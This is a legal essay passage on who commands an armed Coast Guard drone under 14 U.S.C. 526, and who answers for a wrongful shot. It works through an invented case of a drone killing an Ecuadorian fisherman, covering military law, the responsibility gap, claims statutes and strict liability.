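Aviation rules provide better support for remote command under section 526. The National Academies describe federal rules for small drones that refer to a "remote pilot in command," who need not be the person moving the controls. Under the military rules that the Coast Guard follows over the high seas, a drone has an "aircraft commander," who decides how much risk to accept in poor visibility. If a drone can have a commander for avoiding other aircraft, there seems to be no reason it couldn't have one for firing.

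In 2020 it was still unsettled who commands an unmanned boat. An advisory council had recommended in 2011 that the Coast Guard treat remotely operated vessels as manned under the navigation rules, but the Coast Guard had not done so. The National Academies advised it to decide whether the operator ashore is the vessel's commanding officer, and what responsibility the programmers of an autonomous vessel have.

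Software can't be the individual in command under section 526, because Congress replaced "person" with "individual" throughout the section in 2021. Congress made the same change in the section before it, so the amendment was probably meant only to tidy the wording, but the two words can differ in law. "Person" often includes companies, while the Supreme Court held in 2012, in a case about torture claims, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. A federal appeals court followed that reasoning in 2022 in holding that an AI system can't be an inventor on a patent. Coito mentions a suggestion that an autonomous ship might be its own master. Whatever the merits of that idea for rescue, it can't apply to command under section 526.

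The new wording was still in force in February 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Stopping vessels; indemnity for firing at or into vessel*. However, that copy of the Code may not include every change from the Coast Guard act that Congress passed in December 2025.

### Sinclair's argument

Sinclair argues that American and international law already allow the Coast Guard to use armed drones, even very autonomous ones. The argument covers only drug cases on the high seas, and it depends on the Coast Guard continuing to require an admiral's statement of no objection before warning shots and disabling fire. Sinclair concludes that this requirement keeps a person in command of the drone. In 2020, the National Academies cited the article as useful guidance in case the Coast Guard considered arming its drones, but cautioned that the service might need a human in the loop.

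The admiral's statement leaves the decision to fire with someone else, so it is not obvious why it should have this effect. The argument is stronger if it also rests on the request for clearance. Before an admiral can clear a shot, someone has to learn about the boat, describe it and ask. That person knows about this particular boat and can presumably call off the drone. They might command the drone without flying it or aiming its gun, just as a captain can command a ship without touching the wheel.

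One weakness is that software could fill in the request. A duty officer might forward it after a quick look, and the admiral might approve it before anyone had told the boat to stop. The form would then carry two names, although neither person had exercised command when it mattered.

The Coast Guard always decides by internal orders who commands a cutter or an aircraft, and Congress wrote section 526 on that assumption. This weakens the concern that a policy the Coast Guard can change whenever it likes should not determine whether a shot is lawful under an act of Congress. But a statement of no objection only implies that someone is in command of a drone, whereas an order would put someone in command directly.

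Sinclair concludes that the answers to two other questions depend on the type of drone: who judges whether a warning shot would be too dangerous, and who receives the indemnity. The wording of section 526 shows why.

Command and indemnity work nearly the same way for a remotely piloted drone as for a helicopter. The commander at the console looks for swimmers or fishing boats near the target and decides whether a warning shot is safe. The indemnity then covers the commander, as well as the gunner and camera operator who were following the commander's directions. The commander sees less than a helicopter pilot would, but the section does not require the commander to have a good view.

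Supervised drones are a harder case. Suppose the software recommends skipping the warning because it has detected a second boat nearby. An operator in the loop who checks the picture and agrees has made the determination that the section requires. An operator on the loop who lets the recommendation stand probably has not, because Congress used the word "determines," and staying silent for a few seconds is a weak form of determining. If nobody made the determination, the shot was not fired under the section, and the operator may have no indemnity. Anyone asked to supervise such a drone would therefore have a personal reason to insist on approving each decision.

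### A drone that the Coast Guard owns and flies

The simplest case would be an armed version of the Coast Guard's new MQ-9Bs, if Congress lifted its ban on arming them. Such a drone would be a Coast Guard aircraft, so it would be authorized without further conditions, and nobody from the Coast Guard would have to be aboard. Sinclair likewise concludes that an armed drone qualifies if the Coast Guard both owns and operates it. Hill's *First Coast Guard aerial vehicle pilot gets his wings* reports that the service has begun to qualify its own drone pilots. The person at the controls could therefore be a commissioned officer with powers under section 522.

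The remaining question is which member of the Coast Guard is in command. The pilot is the natural candidate, as in a helicopter, but a large drone may also have a mission commander who directs the pilot, and the captain of a nearby cutter may be directing the whole pursuit. Section 526 refers to "the individual," in the singular. If each of these three people believed another was in command, the gunner might fire without a valid order.

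Because an MQ-9 flies for so long, several crews may take turns at the controls, a complication that helicopter crews rarely face. One commander might fire the warning shots and then hand over to another, who fires at the engine ten minutes later. The section requires the individual who fires into the boat to have fired the warning first, though a court might well treat the two commanders as holding the same post. The Coast Guard could avoid the problem by forbidding a change of commander between the first warning shot and the end of the pursuit.

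The indemnity works well in this case because the gunner, the camera operator and a technician who keeps the link running during the chase would all be acting under the commander's direction.

### A drone that a contractor flies

Sinclair's conclusion does not cover the contractor-owned drones that now fly from cutters. They might count as Coast Guard aircraft because they work only for the Coast Guard while aboard. But Congress wrote a separate rule in 2010 for "any other" vessel or aircraft on noncommercial government service, and that rule would have little purpose if every hired aircraft counted as the Coast Guard's own.

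A contractor's drone would probably meet most of the 2010 rule's requirements. The company makes money, but the flight serves the government and carries nothing for sale. The cutter's captain tells the operators where to send the drone, which looks like tactical control. But the rule also requires a Coast Guard member who is assigned and conducting a mission "on" the aircraft, and a V-BAT has no room for a person.

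Taken literally, the requirement would exclude every drone that the Coast Guard doesn't own, however closely its members controlled it. The section's history gives some support to a looser reading. In 1999 Congress extended the section to naval aircraft, but only if they had Coast Guard members "on board" and flew from a naval ship. In 2004 it deleted those words and required instead that members be "assigned." A lawyer for the Coast Guard could argue that Congress knew how to demand physical presence and had decided against it. The rule is presumably meant to ensure that someone with police training takes part, and a member at a console can do that.

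The arguments for the literal reading are at least as good. Congress deleted "on board" from the rule for military aircraft, but six years later it wrote the rule for other aircraft with the phrase "conducting a Coast Guard mission on," which most people would take to mean being aboard. It could have written "assigned to" or "controlling." By 2010 the customs agency had been flying Predator drones for about five years, but Congress made no provision for them.

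A court might accept the looser reading if a Coast Guard member flew the drone or gave the order to fire. It would be less likely to do so if the member only watched the video while a contractor did the rest. Until a court rules or Congress changes the wording, a contractor who fires would be taking a considerable risk.

The Coast Guard could avoid the problem by treating the drone as part of the cutter's equipment. A cutter is an authorized vessel, its captain is plainly in command, and section 526 does not specify where the gun has to be, so a shot from the drone would count as a shot from the cutter. This argument might work for a drone that stayed close to the ship. But a court would probably recognize that it would also allow a captain to fire from a rented helicopter without meeting any of the conditions Congress set for aircraft.

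If the drone did qualify, someone would still have to be in command of it. By ordinary aviation standards, that would be the company's pilot. Section 526 does not require the person in command to belong to the Coast Guard, so it might give a contractor's employee the power to shoot at a boat. The Coast Guard could prevent this by formally putting one of its officers in command and limiting the company's pilot to carrying out that officer's instructions.

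That arrangement would also protect the pilot. The indemnity covers "all individuals" who act under the commander's direction, whether or not they wear a uniform. It would cover an employee who fired on the captain's order, but probably not one who kept firing after the captain ordered them to stop. Before 2021 the section protected "persons," and a company itself could have argued that it was one. Congress seems to have removed that argument, perhaps unintentionally, by changing the word to "individuals."

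### A military or customs drone

The wording is slightly more favorable for a military drone. Coast Guard members must be "assigned" on the aircraft, but they don't have to be conducting a mission on it. The assignment must be made under section 279 of Title 10, which section 526 still cites by its old number, 379. The outdated number is harmless, but section 279 itself poses some difficulty because it provides for Coast Guard members to serve on board Navy surface ships in areas where smugglers operate, and does not mention aircraft.

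One sensible way to reconcile the two is to treat a Coast Guard team aboard a Navy ship under section 279 as also assigned to the ship's aircraft, including any drone. This fits the 1999 rule, which covered naval aircraft flying from such ships. It would also help the proposal that the U.S. Naval Institute published in 2017, which began with the Navy's Fire Scout. An Air Force drone flown from a base in Nevada is much harder to fit into the section, because no ship connects it with a Coast Guard team.

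A naval officer might be in command of the drone in this case. Section 526 permits this, and the indemnity would cover that officer and the drone's crew. Navy units under Coast Guard control already follow the Coast Guard's policy on warning shots, so at least the procedure would be familiar.

Customs drones come under the stricter 2010 rule. The Coast Guard's joint program with US Customs and Border Protection is a useful test because its crews are mixed. According to the National Academies, the program had four Coast Guard pilots and ten Coast Guard sensor operators in 2020, but the customs agency owned all the aircraft, ground stations and equipment. If one of those four pilots flew an armed drone on a drug patrol, the case that a member can conduct a mission "on" an aircraft from the ground would be about as strong as it could be. The case would be weaker if a customs pilot flew with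 a Coast Guard sensor operator, and the customs pilot would probably be the individual in command.

Tactical control could be an even bigger obstacle. The joint program watches the southern border and supports Joint Interagency Task Force South, a center in Florida where several agencies track smugglers. If the customs agency or the task force were directing the drone when it found a boat, the Coast Guard would not have tactical control, and the drone would not be authorized even with a Coast Guard pilot. Someone would have to transfer control to the Coast Guard before the first warning shot and record the transfer. Otherwise, the crew might learn only after a shot went wrong that section 526 did not protect them.

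### An autonomous drone

If the Coast Guard owned and operated an autonomous drone, it would be an authorized aircraft like any other. It could display the emblem, follow the boat and fire the warning shot. But it would be hard to identify an individual in command who did more than start the drone.

The best candidate for the individual in command is the officer who launched the drone and set its limits. Commanders have never had to fire the gun themselves, and section 526 treats a gunner's shot as the commander's own. But a gunner fires on an order about a particular boat, whereas the officer who launched the drone gave an instruction about boats in general. This difference weakens the argument that an autonomous drone simply takes the gunner's place. The section lets the individual in command fire at a vessel that "does not stop," and it is doubtful whether an officer can exercise that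 power hours before the drone encounters a vessel.

Whether a drone works alone affects who can be considered in command of it. In a 2018 article on police robots, Sinclair discusses independent and joint patrols separately. If a drone flew ahead of a cutter, the cutter's captain would know about the chase and could call it off, so it would be reasonable to regard the captain as in command. That would be much less convincing if the drone were patrolling alone, a thousand miles from the nearest cutter.

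A drone could meet the warning-shot requirement by firing a warning every time. Software can't make the determination that excuses a warning, because the section reserves it for an individual. If a warning shot would endanger a nearby fishing boat, the drone could stay within the rule by holding its fire and calling a person, though this would let some smugglers escape.

Programmers would probably not be indemnified. They may have written the code years earlier, for a company or a purchasing office, and never have received an instruction from the officer who launched the drone, so it would be hard to say they acted under that officer's direction. Also, the indemnity is for "firing at or into a vessel," which does not obviously include writing software. Coito records a suggestion by the maritime lawyer Craig Allen that a programmer might even be the master of an autonomous ship, which under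 section 526 would give command of a drone to someone who did not know its location.

An engineer aboard the cutter could plausibly be an exception. Suppose the captain asks for a wider safety margin around people during a chase, and the engineer changes the drone's settings to provide it. The engineer is acting under the captain's direction and helping to carry out the shot. If the new setting contained an error and a bullet hit someone, the engineer would have a fair claim to indemnity, unlike a colleague who had made the same error at the company's office a year earlier.

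The officer who launched the drone might be protected from the consequences of the programmers' error while the programmers were not, even if the officer had ignored their warnings about what the software could do. Congress did not design that result, since it wrote the section for people who were all taking part in the same chase. Some people might still think it right to leave programmers unprotected, because the threat of a lawsuit could make them more careful.

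### After the 2025 delegations

Sinclair's argument assumes a policy that the Coast Guard has since begun to loosen. The March 2025 change that Murray describes does not directly affect the argument, since Sinclair wrote about aircraft on the high seas. The later, vaguer delegation of authority over airborne use of force is more serious. If aircraft on the high seas no longer need an admiral's statement, then by Sinclair's reasoning it is no longer certain that a person commands an armed drone.

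Dropping the requirement to get permission before firing would make little difference for a remotely piloted drone, because its pilot, like a helicopter pilot, is in command whether or not an admiral has approved the shot. The requirement matters more for autonomous drones. Without it, no one would have to learn about the boat and describe it before the drone fires, and that step is the best reason to think a person is in command.

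On the other hand, if cutter captains now hold the authority, the person who can clear the shot also launched the drone and may be following it. That captain fits the words "in command" much better than an admiral in Miami does. With delegation, the Coast Guard would lose the second opinion, but it would be clearer who decided to fire.

The Coast Guard could resolve much of the uncertainty by specifying which position is in command of an armed drone. It could say, for example, that the mission commander is in command from the stop order until the boarding team arrives. In 2025 it gave authority to commanding officers and pursuit coxswains, whom everyone on a boat can identify. Naming a position for drones would be more reliable than inferring command from an admiral's message. It would not resolve the uncertainty for a contractor's or customs agency's drone, because only Congress can change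 the requirement for a Coast Guard member "on" the aircraft.

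## Who answers when the fire goes wrong

Section 526 can protect the person who fires, but it doesn't help anyone who is shot. After a bad shot, someone has to decide whether anyone deserves punishment and whether anyone must pay the victim's family. American law handles these questions under different statutes, and the answer to one often doesn't affect the other.

In one invented case, a Coast Guard drone flying from a cutter finds an open boat with two outboard engines, spare fuel and a large tarp, 250 nautical miles off Ecuador. The software rates it a probable go-fast. It is actually a fishing boat from Manta with four men aboard and tuna under the tarp, and a hanging net half covers the registration number on its bow. A petty officer on the cutter supervises the drone, which can't fire without approval. The cutter's captain is the on-scene commander. An admiral ashore has sent a statement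 of no objection after seeing the software's rating and two still pictures.

The drone turns on a blue light and broadcasts an order to stop. The fishermen have lost engines to pirates before, so they speed up. After warning shots, the captain gives permission to disable the boat, the software proposes a shot at the left engine, and the petty officer approves it within three seconds. The round breaks up, and a fragment kills a man crouched behind the engine to switch fuel tanks.

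### Charges under military law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, applies to Coast Guard members in peacetime as well as in war. The most serious charge that might plausibly fit the petty officer is involuntary manslaughter under Article 119, which carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove culpable negligence, meaning carelessness that shows disregard for foreseeable harm to others. Approving the shot might qualify if the man was in plain view beside the engine, but probably not if the engine hid him.

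Negligent homicide, under Article 134, carries up to three years' confinement and requires only simple negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonably careful person would have taken. Civilian criminal law usually demands more fault than that. Dereliction of duty, under Article 92, does not require a death. The petty officer would be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that they had a duty to check the picture for people and neglected it.

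The standard of a reasonably careful person is hard to apply to someone using software that is nearly always right, so a court-martial would probably start with the training. If instructors had taught operators to approve a shot within three seconds, the petty officer met that standard, and some of the blame shifts to whoever wrote the course.

The captain could face charges for their own carelessness, or as a principal under Article 77, which treats someone who commands an offense as having committed it. A lot depends on what the captain knew. If the software had mistaken two fishing boats for go-fasts on the previous patrol and the captain had not told the operators, that looks like dereliction. It might even be manslaughter, because the captain understood a danger that the petty officer did not.

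A homicide charge against the admiral would probably fail because the admiral did not order the shot, and two other people made decisions after the message arrived. A dereliction charge is more realistic if the procedure required the admiral to ask whether a person had confirmed the software's rating. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to pursue murder and manslaughter charges, but commanders still decide on dereliction and negligent homicide. An admiral who had cleared the shot might therefore ordinarily decide whether to charge the petty officer with either of those two offenses. However, military law sends a case to a higher commander if the first one has a personal interest in it.

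All three could argue that they made an honest and reasonable mistake. The petty officer could add that the captain had ordered the shot. Following orders is no defense if any sensible person would have known the order was unlawful. This exception drew wide attention after the US military attacked a boat in September 2025 and then struck the survivors. An order to shoot at an engine isn't obviously unlawful in that way.

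They could also rely on section 526, which protects against "penalties," though it is uncertain whether that includes a court-martial. The software's mistake about the cargo might not matter, because an unmarked boat on the high seas can be examined even if it carries only tuna. The number on the bow is more damaging, because if a careful look would have revealed it, the Coast Guard should have asked Ecuador before shooting, and the protection might fail.

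A contractor's employee operating the drone would normally be outside military law in peacetime, so prosecutors would need a civilian offense that applied on the high seas.

Past cases suggest that none of these people would go to prison. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A Pentagon review found errors but no violation of law, and the department punished nobody. A police shooting should have to meet a stricter standard than a military strike, but Coast Guard investigators also cleared the *Mohawk*'s aircrew after the 2016 death. The Coast Guard would be more likely to remove the captain in the invented case from command, which it can do without proving a crime.

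### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' wrongs that the superior ordered, or knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The best-known early case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission sentenced to death in 1945 over massacres by troops under his command in the Philippines. He argued that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them. The Supreme Court refused to intervene. Later tribunals settled on a more careful test, which requires that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

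The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, because a crime requires a state of mind such as intent or recklessness, and software has neither in any sense that a court would recognize. The duty to punish makes no sense for a drone either, because a captain who grounds it or has engineers retrain its software is repairing it, not punishing it.

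Command responsibility developed to deal with war crimes and other international crimes. A careless shot during a police stop is not one of those, so the doctrine would be hard to apply to the captain, even though the petty officer is a human subordinate. The Uniform Code also has no general article on command responsibility, so prosecutors would have to use dereliction or the rules on principals, which depend on what the captain personally did or neglected.

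This is less of a loss than it may seem, because dereliction already covers the useful part of the doctrine, that a superior who has warning signs must act on them, without requiring a crime by anyone else. If the captain ignored the two earlier mistakes, it makes no difference whether a sailor or a program made them. But dereliction is a much lesser offense than homicide, and the dead man's family may feel that the charge describes poor management rather than a killing.

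### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a machine that learns do not write out all its rules, and its behavior may change with use. Matthias concluded that both the maker and the operator might have too little control to deserve blame for what such a machine does.

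In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow considered who might answer for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the weapon could attack the wrong target, or a commander who can't control its particular choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought it would be wrong to use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires someone who can answer for each death.

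Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic reached a similar conclusion in their 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, mainly through legal analysis. They argued that a commander would escape criminal liability except in unusual cases, such as deploying the weapon to commit a crime, and that legal immunities would block most civil suits against the military and the manufacturers. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

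The usual reply is that people choose to deploy the machine, and someone who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behavior has risked other people's lives and can answer for that. Sinclair quotes Michael Bourbonniere, who has written about weapons in space, as arguing that those who decide to use fully autonomous robots should stay accountable to innocent victims however good the programming was. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that militaries already divide responsibility among the people who set limits, give orders and carry them out, and could do the same for autonomous weapons. Designers could share responsibility too. If the engineers in the fishing-boat case had trained the software on hundreds of go-fasts but only a handful of Ecuadorian fishing boats, the error was primarily theirs.

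These replies have some merit, but they change what the person answers for. Whoever deployed the drone is responsible for taking a risk, and the risk may have been reasonable. If careful trials had found that the software confused boats less often than human observers do, then deploying it was arguably the right decision, even though the man behind the engine died.

One test for a gap in accountability is whether anyone would blame a human who had made the same mistake. A careful observer in a patrol aircraft might also have taken this boat for a smuggler's, since it had the engines, the fuel and the tarp. In that case there is no gap, because the same accident could have happened without the machine and no one would have been to blame. But if the net on the bow was easy to recognize, a human observer who missed it would have been negligent. When software misses it and no one can fairly be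 blamed, using the machine has removed the accountability a human observer would have had.

With a supervised drone, several people may each be slightly at fault. For example, the petty officer may have trusted the software and the captain the tests, while the admiral assumed that someone on the cutter had looked closely and the engineers assumed that an operator would catch their mistakes. Each assumption is understandable, and criminal law does not combine four small faults into one crime. Civil law can come closer, because a government can owe damages for its employees' combined carelessness without singling out one of them for punishment.

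### What the family could claim

The fisherman's widow could ask the American government to pay her voluntarily, or she could sue it. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity, so she could sue only under a statute in which Congress has given that consent. Sinclair concludes that the claims statutes would apply to an armed Coast Guard drone as they do to a crewed aircraft, and they would have the same defects.

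| Statute | Who can claim | What the claimant must show | What could stop a foreign family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Claims Act | Mainly Americans | Fault by service members or employees on duty, or harm from noncombat activities | The act excludes claims that the Foreign Claims Act covers |
| Foreign Claims Act | Inhabitants of foreign countries | That American forces or their noncombat activities caused the death, outside the United States | The death resulted from combat, or officials decline to pay |
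| Public Vessels Act | Anyone harmed, or a dead person's representative | Negligence in operating a government ship, perhaps including its aircraft | The family's country does not allow similar suits by Americans, or officials were making a policy judgment |
| Suits in Admiralty Act | The same | Negligence for which a private party would be liable at sea | Officials were making a policy judgment |
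| Federal Tort Claims Act | The same | Negligence under the law of the place | The act excludes claims that the two admiralty statutes cover |

The Foreign Claims Act offers the easiest route to compensation. Congress passed it to maintain friendly relations abroad, and if the death arose from noncombat activities, the widow need not prove that anyone was careless. She has two years to apply. A claims commission can pay up to $100,000, and the government can approve more. But payment is discretionary, and she can't challenge a refusal in court. The exclusion for combat is also a worry, because the government claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. A police shot at a suspected smuggler is not combat by any ordinary definition, but an official who wanted to refuse the claim could try to call it that.

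If one of the four men had been an American resident, his claim would have come under the Military Claims Act, but it would have been no more enforceable. In a suit by the crew of an Ecuadorian fishing boat, an appeals court held that the act does not waive the government's immunity from suit, according to Justia's *Oswald Tobar, et al v. USA* (2011). The act lets the government pay claims but gives nobody a right to sue.

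### Taking the government to court

When someone dies more than three nautical miles from the American coast, the family's underlying claim comes from the Death on the High Seas Act. The Act compensates a spouse, parent, child or dependent relative for financial loss but not for grief, so a poor fisherman's family would recover little. If he had sent home $4,000 a year and would have worked another 25 years, the loss would be $100,000 before a court reduced it for early payment.

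The claim must come from the dead person's legal representative, which can be a serious obstacle. The families of two Trinidadian men who died in a US missile strike in October 2025 have sued in Boston. The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* (2026) reports that government lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case because the families had filed in the wrong court, had not been formally appointed as representatives and relied on the wrong statute. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), one mother sought that appointment by having her lawyers ask Trinidad's High Court in February to declare her son dead. The court set a hearing for April, moved it three times, and then passed the case to another judge, who chose a date in July. The widow in Manta would probably have less trouble, since a boarding team would have found her husband's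 body.

She would then have to choose the right statute, which could depend on where the drone took off. The Public Vessels Act covers damage by government ships. The same complaint cites a 2003 appeals court decision for the rule that an aircraft launched from a naval vessel to carry out its mission counts as part of that vessel. By that reasoning, a drone flying from a cutter would come under the act, but a Coast Guard MQ-9B flying from an airfield would probably come under the Suits in Admiralty Act.

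The choice matters because foreigners can use the Public Vessels Act only if their own government lets Americans bring similar suits. A Philippine company whose ship collided with a Navy frigate lost its claim for this reason, as Lanahan explains in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. Ecuadorians are better placed because the crew in the case just mentioned persuaded an appeals court that Ecuador allows such suits, according to Justia's *Tobar v. United States* (2013). A family from a country that doesn't allow them would be better off if the drone had come from an airfield, even if the shooting were identical.

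A foreign victim's family can sometimes avoid having to show that their country would allow a similar suit by suing over what happened after the shot. *Uralde v. United States of America* (Black, 2010) concerned the death of Anay Machado Gonzalez, a Cuban passenger in a migrant boat. A Coast Guard officer fired two shotgun rounds into the boat's engine, the boat stopped abruptly, and she hit her head on the side. Coast Guard officers ashore twice refused requests to take her to a hospital by helicopter, and refused again after a physician's assistant examined her. She died in an inflatable boat on the way to land. Her husband sued over the medical care, not the shooting. The court held that the decisions about her care were separate from operating a ship, so he could sue under the Suits in Admiralty Act without showing that Cuba would allow a similar suit. It did not decide whether the Coast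 Guard had been negligent.

A drone makes this kind of claim more likely because it can't fly anyone to a hospital. If the fisherman had lived for an hour while the cutter was still on its way, his family could argue that the Coast Guard should not have fired so far from help, or that it sent a helicopter too late.

The Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual basis for suing the government over accidents, would rarely apply on the high seas because the admiralty statutes take precedence there. It would matter if, for example, an armed drone crashed into a house in San Diego.

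### The exception for policy judgments

The worst obstacle is the discretionary function exception, which keeps courts from awarding damages for choices that officials were free to make and that involve public policy considerations. Congress wrote the exception into the Federal Tort Claims Act, and courts read it into the two admiralty statutes, which don't contain it.

The courts may have been wrong to adopt this exception. In October 2025, Chief Judge William Pryor (2025) pointed out in *Schrade Jones v. USA* that judges created it, and that the Suits in Admiralty Act expressly permits such suits. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless applied the exception in January in *Fiedler v. USA* (2026), to claims that Coast Guard inspectors had overlooked fire hazards on the *Conception*, a dive boat on which 34 people died. The majority thought a 2019 Supreme Court decision had called the exception into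 question but not clearly overruled it. One judge dissented and would have let the families sue. The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide, but for now the exception applies throughout the country.

In the closest real case to the invented one, a widow sued the United States and lost. In May 2011 the USS *Stephen W. Groves*, a Navy frigate in a NATO operation against Somali pirates, confronted a hijacked Taiwanese fishing vessel. The NATO commander had ordered the frigate to use warnings, warning shots and disabling fire. The pirates surrendered after almost an hour of shooting, and a boarding team found one of their hostages, the ship's owner and master Wu Lai-Yu, dead in his sleeping quarters. His widow argued that the sailors should have followed the Coast Guard's rules and fired nonexplosive rounds at the engines. In *Wu Tien Li-Shou v. United States of America*, Wilkinson (2015)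 wrote for a unanimous court that judges "are not naval commanders" and upheld the dismissal of her case. The court relied on the discretionary function exception and also held that military tactics are a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

The fisherman's widow could answer the second point. Wilkinson stressed that the frigate was part of a multinational military operation and not doing ordinary police work, but the Coast Guard was doing ordinary police work when its drone chased her husband. The first point is harder for her to answer, because deciding when to fire involves judgment.

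Her best argument would be that someone broke a specific rule, since nobody has discretion to break one. A rule against firing when there is a "significant possibility" of injury probably isn't specific enough, because it leaves the operator to judge what is significant. A rule against firing with anyone within two meters of the engine would be specific enough. Software needs exact numbers like this, so a drone program could give families a better case than a helicopter crew's general instructions do. That possibility also gives the Coast Guard a reason to keep the numbers in the software's settings rather than in its binding policies.

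The Ecuadorian crew's suit shows the value of a binding promise. In October 2005, a Coast Guard team from the frigate *McClusky* searched their boat, the *Jostyn*, near the Galápagos and towed it to Ecuador. The request to Ecuador for permission to board, quoted in Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2013), promised that if there were no drugs, "the owner of the vessel will be compensated" for damage or losses, on certain conditions. The Coast Guard's law enforcement manual incorporated such promises. The court therefore treated payment as a duty and allowed that part of the case to continue, while the exception blocked the rest. But the promise covered only the boat's owner, for losses to the vessel. On the same terms, the widow in the invented case might get nothing, even if the fishing boat's owner got a new engine.

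The three surviving fishermen might have claims for distress because they were in immediate danger of physical harm when their boat was under fire. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by a man who had spent 36 days on Coast Guard cutters after a drug arrest near St. Thomas. According to Virgin Islands News Online's *USVI*, the judge held that maritime law generally allows damages for negligently caused distress only after a physical impact or immediate danger of physical harm.

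None of this helps if the family can't prove whose drone it was. The Rio Times' *Ecuador Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike* (2026) reports that Ecuadorian fishermen sued in Pittsburgh on November 16, 2026, over a drone attack that burned their boat in March. The Defense Department has denied involvement. Human Rights Watch examined medical records, photographs and vessel-tracking data but could not identify who had launched the drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike Named* (2026). There would be much less doubt about whose drone it was if it displayed the Coast Guard's emblem and its operators followed the service's reporting rules.

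### Suing the people or the company

Even without section 526, the widow would have little chance of winning a suit against the petty officer, the captain or the admiral. When the Suits in Admiralty Act provides a remedy against the government, it bars a suit over the same harm against the employee or agent responsible. That bar may also protect a contractor that flies a drone for the Coast Guard, if the company counts as an agent. A suit based on the Constitution would probably fail too. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to let the parents of a Mexican teenager seek damages from a border patrol agent who had shot him from across the border.

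The drone's manufacturer is a more promising defendant. Product liability applies under maritime law, so the widow could argue that the software's design was defective, that this drone had a fault, or that the manufacturer failed to warn about errors it knew of.

The company would raise the government-contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its copilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward and the water held it shut. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

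This defense is easier to apply to a hatch than to machine-learning software. The Coast Guard might have required the software to recognize 98 percent of go-fasts, but that is a performance target, and the company chose the training data and methods. A court could well decide that the government never approved the feature that killed the fisherman. The company would be safer if Coast Guard engineers had reviewed the training images and set the threshold for a "probable go-fast" themselves. The company would lose the defense if it had known about the two earlier mistakes and said nothing. The defense would also be hard to use for a drone that the Coast Guard bought as a standard commercial product, because the government would have designed very little of it.

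### Strict liability

Sinclair proposed in 2018 that police agencies should be strictly liable when a fully autonomous device uses force inappropriately and causes death or serious injury. Victims would not have to prove negligence. The agency would pay and could then bring the manufacturer into the case. The rule would cover only civil liability, since criminal cases against police officers seldom give victims any relief. Sinclair expected it to make departments take more care with programming and procedures, and to discourage small departments from buying such devices.

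Strict liability would be much better for a family. The widow in Manta could not hope to learn how an American company had trained its software, and she would not need to. It also seems fair for the public, which benefits from catching smugglers, to pay for mistakes instead of one household in a fishing town.

The word "inappropriately" could make fault an issue again. If the government maintained that firing at an unmarked boat was appropriate given the information available, the widow would have to dispute that judgment. A better rule would depend on facts that are easy to establish, such as whether the person who died had threatened anyone.

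If the rule covered only fully autonomous devices, an agency could also escape strict liability by hiring someone to press a button. The rule would not cover the drone in the invented case because the petty officer supervised it, although those three seconds of supervision did not protect the man behind the engine. It would be more sensible to apply the rule whenever software chose the target, whether or not a person approved the shot.

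Sinclair was writing about police within the United States. Applying strict liability to the Coast Guard would require an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from a military aircraft, that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow it. Strict liability might also affect behavior less than Sinclair hoped. The Treasury pays most court judgments against the United States from a permanent fund, so the Coast Guard would bear little of the cost unless Congress took the money from its budget.

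Human Rights Watch raised a different objection in 2015, that paying victims without finding fault does not condemn the wrong or punish anyone for it. That is true, but it is a weak reason to withhold the money, because the government can pay first and investigate the individuals afterward.

### Paid without blame, and blamed without payment

A real case closely resembles the invented one, though it didn't involve a drone. In February 2012, two Italian marines guarding the tanker *Enrica Lexie* off the Indian state of Kerala mistook fishermen for pirates and shot two of them dead. India and Italy argued for years over who could try the marines. In 2020 an international tribunal decided that they were immune from prosecution in India as Italian officials, but that Italy had to pay compensation. Italy paid 100 million rupees, about $1.4 million, and the families received money. India closed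 its case in 2021 and a judge in Rome ended the Italian investigation the next year, so no court convicted anyone.

The *Conception* fire had the opposite result. Its captain was convicted under a federal law on deaths caused by negligent seafarers, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2026, according to Brown Sims' *April 2026 Longshore Maritime Update No. 323* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the same court had ruled that the victims' families could not sue the Coast Guard over its inspections.

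The fisherman's widow could end up with neither a conviction nor compensation. A court-martial might acquit the petty officer because the mistake was reasonable, and a judge might dismiss her lawsuit because the decision to fire was discretionary. She could still complain to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but it can't force the United States to pay. Relatives of Alejandro Carranza Medina filed a complaint there in December 2025 over another boat strike, according to CBS News' *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government*.

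The Coast Guard could prevent much of this without waiting for Congress. The *Jostyn* case showed that courts will treat a promise of compensation as binding if the Coast Guard's manual incorporates it. Before arming a drone, the Coast Guard could extend that promise to cover injured and killed crew members as well as damaged boats, and offer it to every country whose fishermen work where the drone will fly.

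## Whether human approval gives real control

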